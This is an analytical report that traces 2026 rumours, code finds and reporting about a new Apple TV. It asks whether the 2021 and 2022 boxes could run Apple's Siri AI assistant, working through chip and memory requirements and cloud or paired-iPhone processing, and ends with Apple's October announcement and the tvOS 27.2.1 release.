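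The most likely explanation for the wrong A17 Pro prediction is that Perris read the 2025 file correctly and Apple later changed the product. Christoffel wrote that Apple had expected to ship the new Apple TV and HomePod in the fall of 2025 but pushed them back because of the delays to Siri. The delay gave Apple time to pick a newer chip and a reason to do so, since the A17 Pro, two years old in 2025, would have been three by the time the box went on sale.

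The iPad mini supports this explanation. Perris's 2025 findings had pointed to an A19 Pro for the next model, but Apple released it in the fall of 2026 with an A20 Pro. Both delayed products got newer chips than the file had indicated, whereas a misreading could have erred in either direction. Two cases are not many, however. Apple may instead have used the A17 Pro only in test units and never meant to sell an Apple TV with it.

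When the file appeared, Fortune (2025) wrote that references of this kind often confirm "families and classes, if not final specs", and that details can change before release. This fits what happened to the Apple TV. The file correctly indicated that a new box with a chip capable of Apple Intelligence was on the way, but it identified the wrong chip.

Neither prediction about the next Apple TV's chip was evidence about whether existing boxes could run Siri AI. Apple could put a faster chip in a new box for games, or to keep it useful for years, and still offer the same assistant on older ones. The predictions were easy to misread as ruling out the A12 and A15 because Apple's iPhone requirements made the A17 Pro look like the minimum for Apple Intelligence.

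On 25 September, Perris also found an Apple image file for an "Apple TV 4K (4th generation)". MacRumors reported that the picture showed the same exterior as the current model. A finished product image was the best evidence yet that an announcement was close, and the announcement came less than three weeks later. Neither the image nor the identifier showed whether owners would need to buy the new box to get Siri AI.

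### The tvOS 27.2 betas

Apple released tvOS 27.0 on 14 September and began testing version 27.2 two days later, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases First watchOS 27.2, tvOS 27.2 and visionOS 27.2 Betas* (2026). Version 27.0 did not include Siri AI, so any fall launch on Apple TV would have to come in a later update.

AppleInsider reported references in the 27.2 betas to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind Apple Intelligence. In *tvOS 27.2 beta hints at Siri AI coming to new Apple TV*, published by Cult of Mac on 6 October, Chawake (2026) described an Apple Intelligence setting and a new framework for Siri messaging, both found in the code of the third beta. Chawake concluded that Siri AI on Apple TV looked closer, and Apple announced the new box with the assistant a week later.

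The setting was probably the most useful of these clues. Frameworks and model references can be in an operating system long before a feature is ready, but owners see and change settings, so Apple usually has little need to add one until it is preparing a feature for them. The messaging framework is harder to interpret, because it might have been for sending texts by voice or for passing information between parts of Siri. Neither use would show how much of the assistant was coming to Apple TV.

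The code found in October could have been for a new Apple TV or equally for existing boxes. The headline on Chawake's article tied it to a *new* one, which was reasonable a week before the announcement. Developers were installing these betas on the 2021 and 2022 models because no newer model was available, but a tvOS update can also contain code that works only on a model Apple hasn't announced. Telling the two apart would have required finding the switch in the settings of an existing box, or a list of supported models in the code. Chawake described neither, so the October finds made Siri AI in a 27.2 update more likely without showing which boxes would get it.

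## Reports from inside sources about a new Apple TV

For most of 2026, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported that Apple had a new Apple TV ready and was holding it back until the new Siri was finished. He was right that a new box was coming in the fall and would support Siri AI. Several outlets added their own inference that the existing boxes were not powerful enough for the assistant.

The code finds showed what Apple had put into its software, but outsiders had to guess why. Gurman's sources knew Apple's plans, so he could report when the company meant to launch a product and what was delaying it.

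### From a 2025 launch to October 2026

In January 2023, Gurman wrote in *Apple set to challenge Amazon and Google with big move* (2023) that Apple was working on a faster TV set-top box. In December 2024 he reported that a new Apple TV and a new HomePod mini were "scheduled" for 2025, according to MacRumors' *New Apple TV and HomePod Mini Launching in 2025* (2024). MacRumors' *HomePod Mini 2 and New Apple TV Launch Timeframe Narrowed Down* (2025) quotes him a month later narrowing this to "toward the end of the year". On 5 September 2025 he listed the Apple TV among products "also coming soon", according to MacRumors' *New Apple TV, HomePod Mini, and More Reportedly 'Coming Soon'* (2025). In October, 9to5Mac's *New Apple TV 4K launch and more might be imminent* (2025) suggested, based on store inventory, that the box could arrive any day, but no new Apple TV had been released by the end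 of the year.

The following March, Gurman reported that Siri was the reason for the delay. Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) described how Siri had also delayed a home display code-named J490. Apple had first scheduled the display for spring 2025, postponed it to finish the new Siri, planned it again for March 2026 and then postponed it until later in the year. Gurman also linked the updated Apple TV and HomePod to "new artificial intelligence features", according to MacRumors' *New Apple TV 4K and HomePod Likely Won't Launch Until New Siri* (2026). MacRumors' *New Apple TV and HomePod Mini Remain 'Ready' to Launch* (2026) reported that on 22 March he said both products had been "ready" since the previous year and Apple was holding them for Siri.

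His newsletter of 31 May, eight days before Apple announced Siri AI, gave the fullest account. MacRumors' *New Apple TV and HomePod Mini Are 'Nearly Ready' to Launch* (2026) quotes him as writing that the hardware had been "done for months" and that employees at Apple's headquarters were already using both devices. 9to5Mac's *New Apple TV, HomePod mini set to launch this fall* quotes another passage, in which he wrote that Apple had designed them "to launch in tandem with the new Siri and Apple Intelligence updates". He expected the box to look much the same and thought the remote might be "refreshed in some form".

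After Apple introduced Siri AI in June, Gadget Hacks listed it, other Apple Intelligence features and a revised remote as the expected additions, citing 9to5Mac's account of Gurman's reporting. It warned that the evidence was stronger for some of these than for others, and treated Siri AI as the main one. On 28 July, Gurman called the new Apple TV and HomePod mini "nearly ready to launch". According to MacRumors' *New Apple TV and HomePod Mini Reportedly 'Nearly Ready to Launch'* (2026), both would come out in the fall with faster processors that support Siri AI.

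By then many of MacRumors' readers had lost patience. "Well, he'll be right eventually, I suppose", one had written under the May article. The complaint was fair, since anyone who keeps renewing a forecast will eventually be right if the product ever comes out. But Gurman's forecast had also improved. In 2025 he had given only a date, but by 2026 he was also saying that the box would wait for the new Siri, so he would have been plainly wrong if a new Apple TV had appeared that spring with the old assistant.

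He did not give an exact date until 30 September, when he reported that Apple would unveil the products on 13 October, according to Levytam's *Apple Targets October 13 for Smart Home Hub, New HomePod mini* (2026). On 11 October he published the specifics, which MacRumors' *New Apple TV 4K, HomeView, and HomePod Mini* (2026) collected into a list of 16 details, including the name of the home display, HomeView. MacRumors reported that he also named the A19 chip for the Apple TV and said Apple had tested a remote with a speaker, to make it easier to find between couch cushions. Apple had confirmed only the date, in a teaser with the words "Welcome home", according to Scott's *Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Prepares To Launch New Apple TV 4K* (2026).

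### Sources that readers cannot check

Gurman's July report relied on people "who asked not to be identified because the plans are private", as quoted in MacTrast's *New Apple TV and HomePod Mini ‘Nearly Ready to Launch’* (2026). Bloomberg used almost the same words in March about the home display. Anonymous sources are normal in reporting on a secretive company, and Gurman's could lose their jobs if he named them. But readers can't tell whether a source has used the new box or only heard about it in a meeting. Any developer with a Mac could repeat Christoffel's check of the tvOS 27 app list, while readers have to judge Gurman's report mainly by his record.

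His record is hard to judge because he mostly reports plans. If Apple intended to launch the box in late 2025 and then changed its mind, his report was accurate when he made it, though it was little use to someone who had put off buying an Apple TV. His sources may instead have been too optimistic from the start. The Siri explanation makes a change of plan more likely, because Apple was visibly late with the assistant during the same period.

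In late July, MacRumors, MacTrast, iPhone in Canada and The Next Web all wrote that a new Apple TV was close, but they were retelling one Bloomberg report, so they were not independent evidence. The code finds were better corroboration. The disabled Siri entry found in August came from Apple's own software and also suggested that a new Apple TV was close, though Christoffel needed Gurman's earlier report of the codename to interpret it.

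Low stock in stores, which shoppers could partly check for themselves, predicted a launch less accurately than the anonymous sources did. It helped convince 9to5Mac in October 2025 that a launch was near. In March 2026, Gurman reported that inventory was "running low" again, seven months before the new box was announced.

### What the round-ups added

Bloomberg's reports are largely for subscribers, so many people will have read Gurman's claims in summaries on other sites. Some of these summaries carefully separated what he reported from what came from other sources. In May, 9to5Mac pointed out that he had not said which chips the new products would use, and that the A17 Pro was a general expectation. MacRumors put the A17 Pro and the N1 wireless chip under "earlier rumors", in a separate paragraph from his report. In August, Zac Hall's *New Apple TV 4K* on 9to5Mac attributed Siri support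 to Bloomberg and the A17 Pro to references in Apple's code.

Gizchina's *Apple Prepares to Launch New Apple TV and HomePod Mini This Autumn* (2026) carelessly mixed Gurman's reporting with claims he had not made. It opened by saying that his newsletter "confirms" the news, then listed an A17 Pro with 8 GB of memory among its key points, next to things he had reported. It also stated as fact that the hardware would ship in September with iOS 27, though Gurman had written only that the software was due in the fall. The 8 GB figure proved right and the chip and month proved wrong, but a reader could have attributed all three to Gurman.

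MacRumors' long buying guides had a milder version of the problem. *New Apple TV Waiting for Siri* combined Gurman's reporting with the chip from Apple's code, the site's own guess that Apple might use an A18 or A19 instead, and unattributed "rumors of a price drop." By July, *Everything Coming in the 2026 Apple TV 4K* called a lower price unlikely, because Apple had raised the price of the 2022 box from $129 to $199 in June. The guides were reasonable for shoppers, but they combined claims with very different support. The guess about an A19, which had no source, was a better prediction than the chip found in the code.

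### The forecasts and the outcome

| What Gurman reported | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A new Apple TV in 2025 | December 2024 to September 2025 | None arrived |
| Little new in the box beyond the chip | 31 May 2026 | Too modest |
| A remote possibly "refreshed in some form" | 31 May 2026 | A new remote with Precision Finding |
| A launch in the fall | 28 July 2026 | On sale 13 November |
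| A processor that supports Siri AI | 28 July 2026 | Correct |
| An unveiling on 13 October | 30 September 2026 | Correct |
| An A19 chip | 11 October 2026 | Correct |
| On sale 30 October | 11 October 2026 | Two weeks too early |

Gurman gave 30 October as the sale date for both the Apple TV and the HomePod mini, according to MacRumors' *New Apple TV 4K and HomePod Mini 2* (2026). He was right about the HomePod mini but wrong about the Apple TV, which is surprising because he gave the date only two days before Apple's announcement. His sources may have had one date for both products, or Apple may have changed the Apple TV's date late. He was still right about the season. The earlier expectation of September or October was MacRumors' inference from his phrase "this fall".

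In May, Gurman wrote, "Don't expect much from the Apple TV box other than an updated chip", as quoted by Gizchina. MacRumors' *New Apple TV 4K and Siri Remote Have These 14 New Features* (2026) lists 11 changes to the box alone. Counts like this are generous, and the first item is the chip. But the box also has built-in microphones that can pick up a voice from across a room, which is a real change for a product meant to show off a voice assistant. Gurman was right that the box would look the same, but he somewhat undersold the changes inside.

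Gurman's explanation for the delay fits the Apple TV well. The box went on sale the day Apple released Siri AI for the older models, as one would expect if Apple had been waiting for the assistant to work on tvOS. The explanation fits the HomePod mini less well. Gurman had said on his podcast that both products would "rely on Siri AI", according to Scott, but the new speaker went on sale without it. Apple promised support in a "future software update", according to MacRumors' *Apple Says HomePod Mini 2 Won't Support Siri AI Right Away* (2026). If Apple was willing to sell the speaker with only that promise in October 2026, it could have done so a year earlier. Perhaps it wanted Siri AI to be working on other devices before it promised the assistant to buyers of a speaker.

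It is also unclear what Gurman meant by "ready". He did not name a chip until 11 October, so his reports do not show whether employees were testing the A19 box that customers bought or an earlier version with the A17 Pro that Perris had predicted.

### Whether Gurman ruled out the existing boxes

Gurman says that the new Apple TV will support the new Siri, but he does not seem to have said that the 2021 and 2022 models won't, based on the quotations and summaries of his 2025 and 2026 reporting in MacRumors, 9to5Mac, MacTrast and Gizchina.

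The closest statement is from September 2024, before Siri AI existed under that name. A MacRumors article on Gurman's newsletter, reposted by myschoolworx as *Apple May Launch First iPad-Like Smart Home Accessory Next Year* (2024), said that the existing Apple TV and HomePod "crucially lack the hardware to run AI models". The article attributes its next sentence, about the planned home display, to Gurman, but it is unclear whether the hardware claim is his or MacRumors' own. Even if it is his, it is about running models on the device, and Apple's servers can also run them.

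Other writers made the claim themselves. heise online's *New home device from Apple allegedly later* reported Gurman's forecast of a launch by the end of the year, then added that the current devices had neither the chip technology nor the memory for Apple Intelligence. After the July report, iPhone in Canada's *Apple to Launch New Siri AI Smart Home Devices This Fall* (2026) wrote that the Apple TV and HomePod mini needed faster processors to run Siri AI "at all". That is a stronger claim than Gurman's, which was that the new processors would support Siri AI. MacRumors hedged more. One of its buying guides said that the new Siri features "will likely require" more memory and a faster chip, while its July guide and *Here's What's Coming in the 2026 Apple TV* said "may".

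The inference was natural, because a report that a new chip supports a feature usually leaves the impression that the old one does not. Apple had also apparently held back a finished product to wait for Siri AI, so it presumably saw the assistant as a reason to buy the new box. The Next Web's *Apple’s new smart home hardware has been finished for months* called Siri AI "the assistant that justifies" the new hardware.

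But some of the same writers had already described cloud processing as a way around the hardware problem. In May, 9to5Mac said that the S9, the Apple Watch chip expected in the new HomePod mini, could not run Apple's models locally, so any Apple Intelligence features on the speaker would probably rely on the cloud. Gizchina agreed about the speaker, and in the same article called the A15 in the 2022 Apple TV "unable to run Apple Intelligence". Neither site considered whether an existing Apple TV could also use Apple's servers.

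Gurman's reporting therefore gave owners good reason to expect a new box with Siri AI in the fall, but very little information about the box they already had. On 14 October, after the announcement, MacRumors' *Which Apple Home Devices Get Siri AI, and When* (2026) still acknowledged "some confusion" about which new and existing home products would support the assistant.

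## Reasoning from the hardware: could the 2021 and 2022 boxes run Siri AI?

The code finds and Gurman's reports didn't establish whether the 2021 and 2022 Apple TV boxes could run Siri AI. In August, several writers reasoned that it would probably need a new box, because Apple's AI features need a fairly recent chip and plenty of memory, and the existing boxes have neither. They had the hardware right, but their conclusion was wrong because a box can offer an assistant without running the AI models behind it.

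### What T3 and 9to5Mac told owners

On 19 August, the day after 9to5Mac reported the disabled Siri entry in tvOS 27, T3 said in a headline that Siri AI was "confirmed" for Apple TV, then asked, "but will it work on current boxes?" In the article, T3's news editor, Rik Henderson, wrote more carefully that the code "suggests" tvOS 27 will include the assistant. He thought the only question left was whether existing boxes would get it or owners would have to buy a new one. The Dutch site iCulture also asked that month whether it would work on current boxes.

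Henderson wrote that there had long been suggestions that Apple would launch a new box once Siri AI was available, "as the current-gen model doesn't have a chipset capable of running it". (A chipset is a device's main processor and the parts that support it.) He did not say who had made these suggestions, and he stated as fact that the chipset was too weak. His only support was the age of the box, which Apple had released about four years earlier, long before it introduced Apple Intelligence.

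Power and memory explain Apple's June list of supported devices better than chip age does. The list includes Macs and iPads with the M1, which dates from 2020, a year before the A15 in the 2022 Apple TV. But the M1 is more powerful, and every device that uses it has at least 8 GB of memory. Henderson was probably right that the A15 box could not run Apple's models well, though not for the reason he gave.

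Henderson expected Siri AI to be part of tvOS 27 in September. He also hoped for a new box alongside the next iPhones, at an event then expected on 9 September. Both came later. He thought Apple would want the assistant on a television because it could help people find something to watch and let them control their homes in ordinary language, and because it would fit Apple's talk of "One Siri" on every device. These are reasons to put Siri AI on as many boxes as possible, including those already in people's homes, so they count slightly against the idea that Apple would limit it to new hardware.

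9to5Mac had been more definite five days earlier. In *tvOS 27 could push you to upgrade to new Apple TV 4K*, Christoffel (2026) gave owners two reasons to buy the coming box. One was that tvOS 27 had dropped support for two older boxes, which he thought many households still used. That was a decent reason for those households to replace their boxes, but the 2022 model could also run tvOS 27.

For owners of the 2021 and 2022 boxes, only his other reason mattered. Christoffel wrote that, according to reporting, Apple was about to launch hardware "that will be required to unlock the overhauled Siri". But Gurman had reported only that the new processor would support Siri AI, not that Siri AI would require it. Christoffel also expected the assistant to do everything on a television that it did elsewhere.

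A reader whose comment had 50 likes objected that Christoffel was already trying to sell a box whose features nobody knew. Apple had not announced the box, its price or its requirements, so it was too early to advise anyone to buy it.

On 18 August, Christoffel left open whether Siri AI would work on existing hardware. By the end of the month, in 9to5Mac's *New Apple TV 4K is coming*, he expected it to come to tvOS 27, "likely only on new hardware". No find published in between showed that the older boxes were too weak.

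### The argument from the chips

Neither writer set out the reasoning in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Among Apple's A-series chips, the kind in iPhones and Apple TV boxes, only the A17 Pro and later ones support Apple Intelligence.
2. Siri AI depends on Apple Intelligence.
3. The 2021 Apple TV has an A12, and the 2022 model has an A15 and 4 GB of memory.
4. Therefore neither box can run Siri AI.

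Good evidence supported the chip requirement. 9to5Mac's *New Apple TV 4K is coming*, an earlier article with the same main title as the August one, gives the A17 Pro as the minimum chip for Apple Intelligence. Apple's June list is consistent with this. It includes the iPhone 15 Pro, which has an A17 Pro, but not the standard iPhone 15, which has an A16, or the iPhone 13, in which Apple introduced the A15. eWeek also contrasted the A17 Pro with the A15, and called the processor in the next Apple TV "central to whether it can run the new Siri".

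MacRumors also expected a new box with an A17 Pro or later to have at least 8 GB of memory, twice as much as the 2022 model, and wrote that the extra memory would let it support some Apple Intelligence features.

The conclusion still proved false, at least in the sense that mattered to owners. By mid-October, Christoffel (2026), in *Siri AI coming to older Apple TV 4K models, here’s what’s compatible*, and Henderson (2026), in *Hold on, your existing Apple TV 4K is getting a Siri AI update too*, were both reporting the opposite of what they had expected. Henderson now asked readers whether they really needed to upgrade.

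A box can "run" Siri AI in a strong sense, where its own chip and memory run the AI models, or in a weaker sense, where a person can press the button on the remote, ask a question and get an answer from the new assistant. Apple's chip requirement is evidence about the strong sense, but owners wanted to know about the weaker one. Using the requirement to answer their question assumes that the box itself must run the models.

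The Apple Watch was already an exception to that assumption. The Series 9's chip is far less powerful than an A17 Pro, but Apple had included the watch on the June list, provided a suitable iPhone was nearby.

### How much memory a model needs

A rough calculation can help us judge whether the 2022 box could have run Apple's models entirely by itself, but it can't settle the question.

Apple explained in its June account of its models that a conventional model needs all its parameters, also called weights, in active memory, because fetching them from storage for every word would be too slow. Apple's smaller on-device model, which has 3 billion parameters, is a conventional model.

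The memory the model takes up depends on how many bits the device uses to store each parameter. Using fewer bits, a technique called quantization, makes the model smaller but less precise. In the June account, Apple wrote that it had compressed its models "substantially" but did not give the number of bits, so the figures below are illustrative and do not measure the 2026 model. At 2 bits each, 3 billion parameters take up 6 billion bits, which is 0.75 GB at 8 bits per byte.

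| Bits per parameter | Memory for 3 billion parameters | Share of the 2022 box's 4 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 GB | 19% |
| 4 | 1.5 GB | 38% |
| 16 | 6 GB | 150% |

Two bits per parameter is a realistic figure because Apple used it for the previous generation. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model of about 3 billion parameters compressed from 16 bits to 2, with 4 bits for the table that turns pieces of text into numbers. Four bits is more common elsewhere. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits by 2026. The survey also disputes that Apple used 2 bits throughout, but Apple's report is the better authority.

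The weights of a 3-billion-parameter model would fit in the 2022 box with room to spare, but a working assistant needs memory for more than the weights. As a model reads a request and writes an answer, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. In 2025, Apple kept the cache small by storing its values at 8 bits and by letting one part of the model reuse the results of another, which cut the cache's memory use by 37.5%. That model also had a separate component for understanding images, with another 300 million parameters, and small add-ons called adapters that recovered some of the quality lost in compression.

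The box also needs memory for tvOS and whatever is on the screen. This may be a bigger problem on a television than on a phone. A phone can often close a background app to make room for a model, but someone who asks Siri about an actor during a film expects the film to keep playing. The box could load the model only when someone presses the Siri button, but then the viewer would have to wait.

Apple also couldn't easily shrink the model further. In the 2025 report, compression from 16 bits per parameter to 2 lowered the on-device model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 67.8 to 64.4, and its score on a test of following instructions from 85.1 to 82.3. These losses are modest for such a large saving, but at 2 bits per parameter there is little left to remove. A model with fewer parameters would take less memory, but Apple would have to train and maintain it for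 a product with relatively few users.

Apple also seems to leave far more spare memory than the calculation suggests. Its larger on-device model loads at most 4 billion parameters at a time, which would take 1 GB at 2 bits each or 2 GB at 4 bits. But Apple required an iPad or Mac to have at least 12 GB to use it. By that standard, 4 GB looks like too little for the smaller model, even if it could fit.

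The calculation also leaves out speed. A model might fit in memory and still answer too slowly, which would have been more likely on the 2021 box with its older A12 chip. Nobody outside Apple could know how slow either box would be without testing it.

The existing boxes could still run some AI. MacRumors quotes Apple's description of a tvOS 26 feature that uses "on-device intelligence" to caption FaceTime calls. The feature is weak evidence about Siri AI, because turning speech into text takes a much smaller model than holding a conversation. The 2022 box could probably run some parts of a voice assistant, but probably not Apple's 3-billion-parameter model to a standard that Apple would accept.

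### A nearby device or Apple's servers

Apple can process a request made to an Apple TV on the box, on another device in the home, or on Apple's servers. Only processing on the box requires an Apple TV powerful enough to run a language model.

The box could also rely on a nearby device. The viewer would speak into the remote, and the box would send the request over the home network to an iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence. The iPhone would run the model, or pass harder requests to Apple's servers, and send back the result. The box would then show the answer or open the right app. Apple had not explained how it divides the work between the watch and the phone, so this is only a sketch of how it could have worked on a television.

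The Apple TV has no camera, but since tvOS 17 people have been able to make FaceTime calls on it using the camera of a connected iPhone or iPad. MacRumors noted this in the same August article that said Siri AI would likely need a new box. An AI model would be harder to share than a camera, but in both cases the box would rely on a device that many of its owners already have.

Siri AI also draws on messages and emails, which people keep on their phones, not on their Apple TV. Even a box with the newest chip might need help from an iPhone, or some new way of reaching the owner's data, to answer a question like "what time did Anna say she was coming?"

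With the server route, the box would contact Private Cloud Compute directly. Even the newest iPhone depends on servers for some requests. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s new Foundation Models explained* reports that Apple has paired an on-device model with a larger one on its servers since 2024. Apple described three server models in June 2026. It called one, AFM 3 Cloud, its "server-side workhorse", and intended another, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, for the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning. Apple ran AFM 3 Cloud Pro on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers.

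In the 2025 report, Apple wrote that its small on-device model was good at summarizing, extracting information and short dialogue, but "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". Apple's human graders preferred the 2026 model's answers on 45.6% of prompts and the older model's on 23.3%, but the new model is the same size. Many of the questions people might ask a television, about actors, history or what to watch next, call for broad or current knowledge. A larger model on a server or a web search would often answer them better, whatever chip the box had.

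Apple could also combine the two routes, using the phone for personal questions and the servers for general ones.

### Would Apple take either route?

Even if Apple could have offered Siri AI on the older boxes, it might have chosen not to. In August there were reasonable arguments for expecting either decision.

Apple's treatment of older iPhones was the best reason for doubt. An iPhone 13 could send every request to Apple's servers, but Apple did not offer Siri AI on it. It was unclear why Apple would use its servers to support a television box with the same A15 chip. Apple had relaxed the requirements for the watch but still excluded several older models, even if their owners had a suitable iPhone.

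Apple also had financial reasons to leave out the older boxes. Requests that a device handles itself use no Apple server time, while an older box that relied on Private Cloud Compute would add to the server load for years without bringing in another sale. Apple had a new box to sell, and Siri AI was the most obvious reason for someone with a working Apple TV to buy it.

eWeek had raised the problem that televisions are shared, which would complicate the phone route in particular. A watch pairs with one person's phone, but an Apple TV may be in a room with four people and four iPhones, or with nobody who owns an iPhone. The box did have user profiles, and tvOS 26 already used the active profile to decide whose call notifications to show. But households would share the new box too, so sharing was more a reason to expect a delay than to think Apple would leave out the older models.

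On the other hand, relying on servers suits an Apple TV better than a phone. An Apple TV stays plugged in, so sending data doesn't drain a battery, and people use it mainly for streaming, so it nearly always has an internet connection. Working offline is a good reason to run a model on a phone, but it matters much less on a box that is of little use without the internet.

Apple TV is also a much smaller business for Apple than the iPhone, Mac, iPad or even the watch, as Christoffel noted at the start of his 14 August article. Serving the older boxes would therefore cost far less than serving every older iPhone, and Apple would lose fewer sales. If Apple required a nearby iPhone, some households would have another reason to buy a newer one. The small size of the business is the main reason not to give too much weight to the comparison with the iPhone 13.

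Apple had also begun to connect its home products to its servers. Its plans for home camera recordings and the "Apple Intelligence Report" menu that 9to5Mac reported in late August were not clearly about Siri, but both made it easier to imagine an existing box using AI that ran elsewhere.

In August, this evidence made Siri AI on the older boxes less likely than not, but much more likely than a reader would think from T3's remark about the chipset. A fair estimate was perhaps one in three for the 2022 box and slightly lower for the 2021 box, since Apple might have wanted a faster chip even for passing requests along. Those odds were too low to promise anyone an update, but they were no reason to give up on a working box. The new box was not yet on sale, so owners lost nothing by waiting for Apple to announce the requirements.

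## What Apple announced and released in October and November 2026

On 13 October 2026, Apple announced a new Apple TV 4K "supercharged by Siri AI". The company said in a footnote to the press release that the 2021 and 2022 models would also support the assistant, which settled the question about older boxes. Apple released the free update for them a month later, on the day the new box went on sale. Siri AI works only for households with a fairly recent iPhone or iPad, and Apple's wording applies that condition to the new box as well.

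### The fourth-generation box

Apple claims that the A19 chip in the new model has a processor up to 50% faster than its predecessor's and graphics up to twice as fast. The chip can also decode AV1, a video format that needs less data for a high-quality picture. *The Apple TV 4K Gets Siri AI, an A19 Chip* (Voorhees, 2026) lists Wi-Fi 7, Bluetooth 6 and 128 GB of storage among the other specifications.

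On the television, Siri AI fills the screen when a viewer is looking for something to watch. A viewer who asks which Apple TV shows won Emmys this year sees poster art and suggestions such as "More award-winning comedies". During a show, the answer appears in a small overlay so the viewer can keep watching. Apple's example questions are where the series *Pluribus* was filmed and whether a program is appropriate for a 15-year-old.

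Adorno (2026) reports in *Your Apple TV 4K Just Got An Unexpected Big Upgrade* that Apple left out some Apple Intelligence features that would make little sense on a television, including custom emoji, image generation and writing tools. He was unsure whether Apple would also limit the assistant to entertainment and its own services. Apple promises "broad world knowledge" and actions across apps, but the sample requests in its release are all about choosing or discussing something to watch.

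The three far-field (long-range) microphones are probably the most important new hardware for a voice assistant. Echo cancellation separates the voice from the sound of the show, so a person can say "Siri" or "Hey Siri" without the remote. Owners of the 2021 and 2022 boxes have to press the Siri button on the remote and speak into it.

The box can also act as a smart home hub. Among the hub features, Apple lists descriptions of camera activity and summarized notifications, which Apple Intelligence generates and the Home app shows. This is evidently the camera feature from the June developer notes, which some writers had taken as a possible clue about Siri.

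The new remote keeps the familiar design but can play a sound when it gets lost. It also supports Precision Finding, which requires an iPhone Air, an iPhone Duo, or an iPhone 17 or later other than the 17e. The remote works with the Apple TV HD and every Apple TV 4K, and Apple sells it separately, according to Quintet (2026), in *Your Older Apple TV 4K Gets Siri AI in Canada Too*. An owner can therefore add it to an old box, but it does not make the box hands-free.

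The new box costs $299, which is $100 more than the 2022 model cost after Apple's June price increase and $170 more than it cost before. The price is £299 in the UK and AU$449 in Australia, according to TechRadar's *Your older Apple TV will get a free upgrade soon*, and Quintet gives $429 for Canada. Voorhees called the American price disappointing but understandable.

### The footnote about older models

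Christoffel, writing in 9to5Mac on the morning of the announcement, quoted Apple's footnote that Siri AI is "available as a beta on Apple TV 4K ...". Those models include every Apple TV that can run tvOS 27, whereas several iPhones that run iOS 27 keep the old assistant.

The update brings the assistant to older boxes. The far-field microphones, the A19 chip and surround sound from four HomePod speakers remain exclusive to the new model, as Quintet had already explained on 13 October. Henderson was therefore too generous in T3 in writing that the update seemed to bring existing models "in line with" the new box.

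Apple did not say whether Siri AI itself would work differently on the older models. A month later, Velasco (2026), in *Buying A $299 Apple TV 4K For Siri AI?*, still found no information about differences. He thought the $299 price would be much harder to justify if the experience on the older models came close to that on the new box.

### From tvOS 27 to tvOS 27.2.1

Owners of the older boxes had to wait through two releases before they got Siri AI.

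| Date in 2026 | Release | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | tvOS 27 | No |
| 26 October | tvOS 27.2 | Not on the 2021 and 2022 boxes |
| 2 November | A new build of tvOS 27.2 for the 2026 box | Reportedly switched on |
| 13 November | tvOS 27.2.1 | On the 2021 and 2022 boxes |

Apple said at its October announcement that older models would get the assistant with tvOS 27.2, according to Charlton's *Older Apple TV 4K Models to Gain Apple Intelligence and Siri AI* (2026), but the update did not bring it to them. The main addition in tvOS 27.2 was four-speaker surround sound, according to a MacRumors passage quoted in Tsai's *tvOS 27.2* (2026), and older boxes could not use this feature. Their owners did get an option to shuffle all the screen savers and support for sign language in the Apple TV app, two of the changes described in Christoffel's *tvOS 27.2 adds three new features to your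 Apple TV 4K* (2026).

On 2 November, Apple released another build of tvOS 27.2, numbered 24K154, for the new box only. Tsai quotes 9to5Mac's report of a post on X by the account itspdfu. According to the post, the build turned on Siri AI, which Apple had until then restricted to internal versions. Chawake (2026), in *Apple ships new tvOS 27.2 build for upcoming Apple TV 4K*, wrote only that the build was "potentially enabling" the assistant. One X account is thin evidence, but the claim is plausible because the box was due on sale 11 days later with Siri AI as its main attraction. If it is right, tvOS 27.2 had Siri AI on the new box but not on other models, so the version number alone was not enough to tell which assistant a box would have.

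On 13 October, Adorno wrote that Apple TV owners could get a glimpse of Siri AI by installing the beta of tvOS 27.2, and Quintet also wrote that it would arrive through that beta. They had probably confused the tvOS beta with the beta label on Siri AI. In its footnote, Apple uses "beta" to mean that Siri AI itself is unfinished, even in a public release of tvOS. If Apple really had kept the feature to internal builds, anyone who followed Adorno's advice in October installed test software and still had the old Siri.

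By 13 November, Apple had added the older boxes to its support page on Siri AI requirements, as AppleInsider reported in *Siri AI is coming to Apple TV 4K, including models from 2021* (2026). The page listed tvOS 27.2.1, which was not out yet. TecStudio's *Apple TV 4K antigos devem receber Siri com IA no tvOS 27.2.1* (2026) repeated 9to5Mac's guess that the update might come that day or early the following week. Velasco wrote that afternoon that Apple had given no timeline, and a little later Hardy told Cult of Mac's readers to install the update.

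According to Levytam's *tvOS 27.2.1 Release Notes* (2026), Apple's notes for the update list Siri AI, improved search, personal context and the four-speaker setup. MacRumors, quoted by Tsai, wrote that the update is for every Apple TV 4K that supports tvOS 27. Owners install it from the software update screen, under System in the box's settings.

### The iPhone or iPad in the room

Apple described the role of a second device in several places, and the descriptions differ in how much they demand.

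The main text of the October press release has the loosest iPhone requirement. Apple wrote that, with an Apple Intelligence-enabled iPhone, Siri AI on the television can use a person's own information to handle a request like "Play the show Alinda recommended". On its own, this suggests that a household without an iPhone would lose only the personal requests and could still ask about Emmy winners.

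The setup rules are stricter. According to both Charlton and Quintet, the home owner must have an iPhone or iPad that supports Apple Intelligence and runs the latest software. Siri AI must be turned on and set to a supported language. The home owner is the person who controls the household in Apple's Home app, which others can join as members. Quintet adds that personal requests also require a paired Apple Intelligence device, so the home owner's iPhone or iPad is needed for any use of the assistant, not just personal requests.

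The November support page states the requirements most plainly. Velasco quotes it as requiring a "Siri AI-enabled, paired device nearby", in addition to tvOS 27.2.1 and a second-generation or later box. TecStudio correctly told its readers that installing the new tvOS would not be enough.

The support page should carry the most weight, because it is the latest of the three and its purpose is to list requirements. An owner of a 2021 or 2022 box should therefore expect to need:

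- tvOS 27.2.1
- a home owner with an eligible iPhone or iPad on which Siri AI is turned on
- a paired device with Siri AI nearby when someone uses the assistant

In many homes, one iPhone will meet both of the last two conditions.

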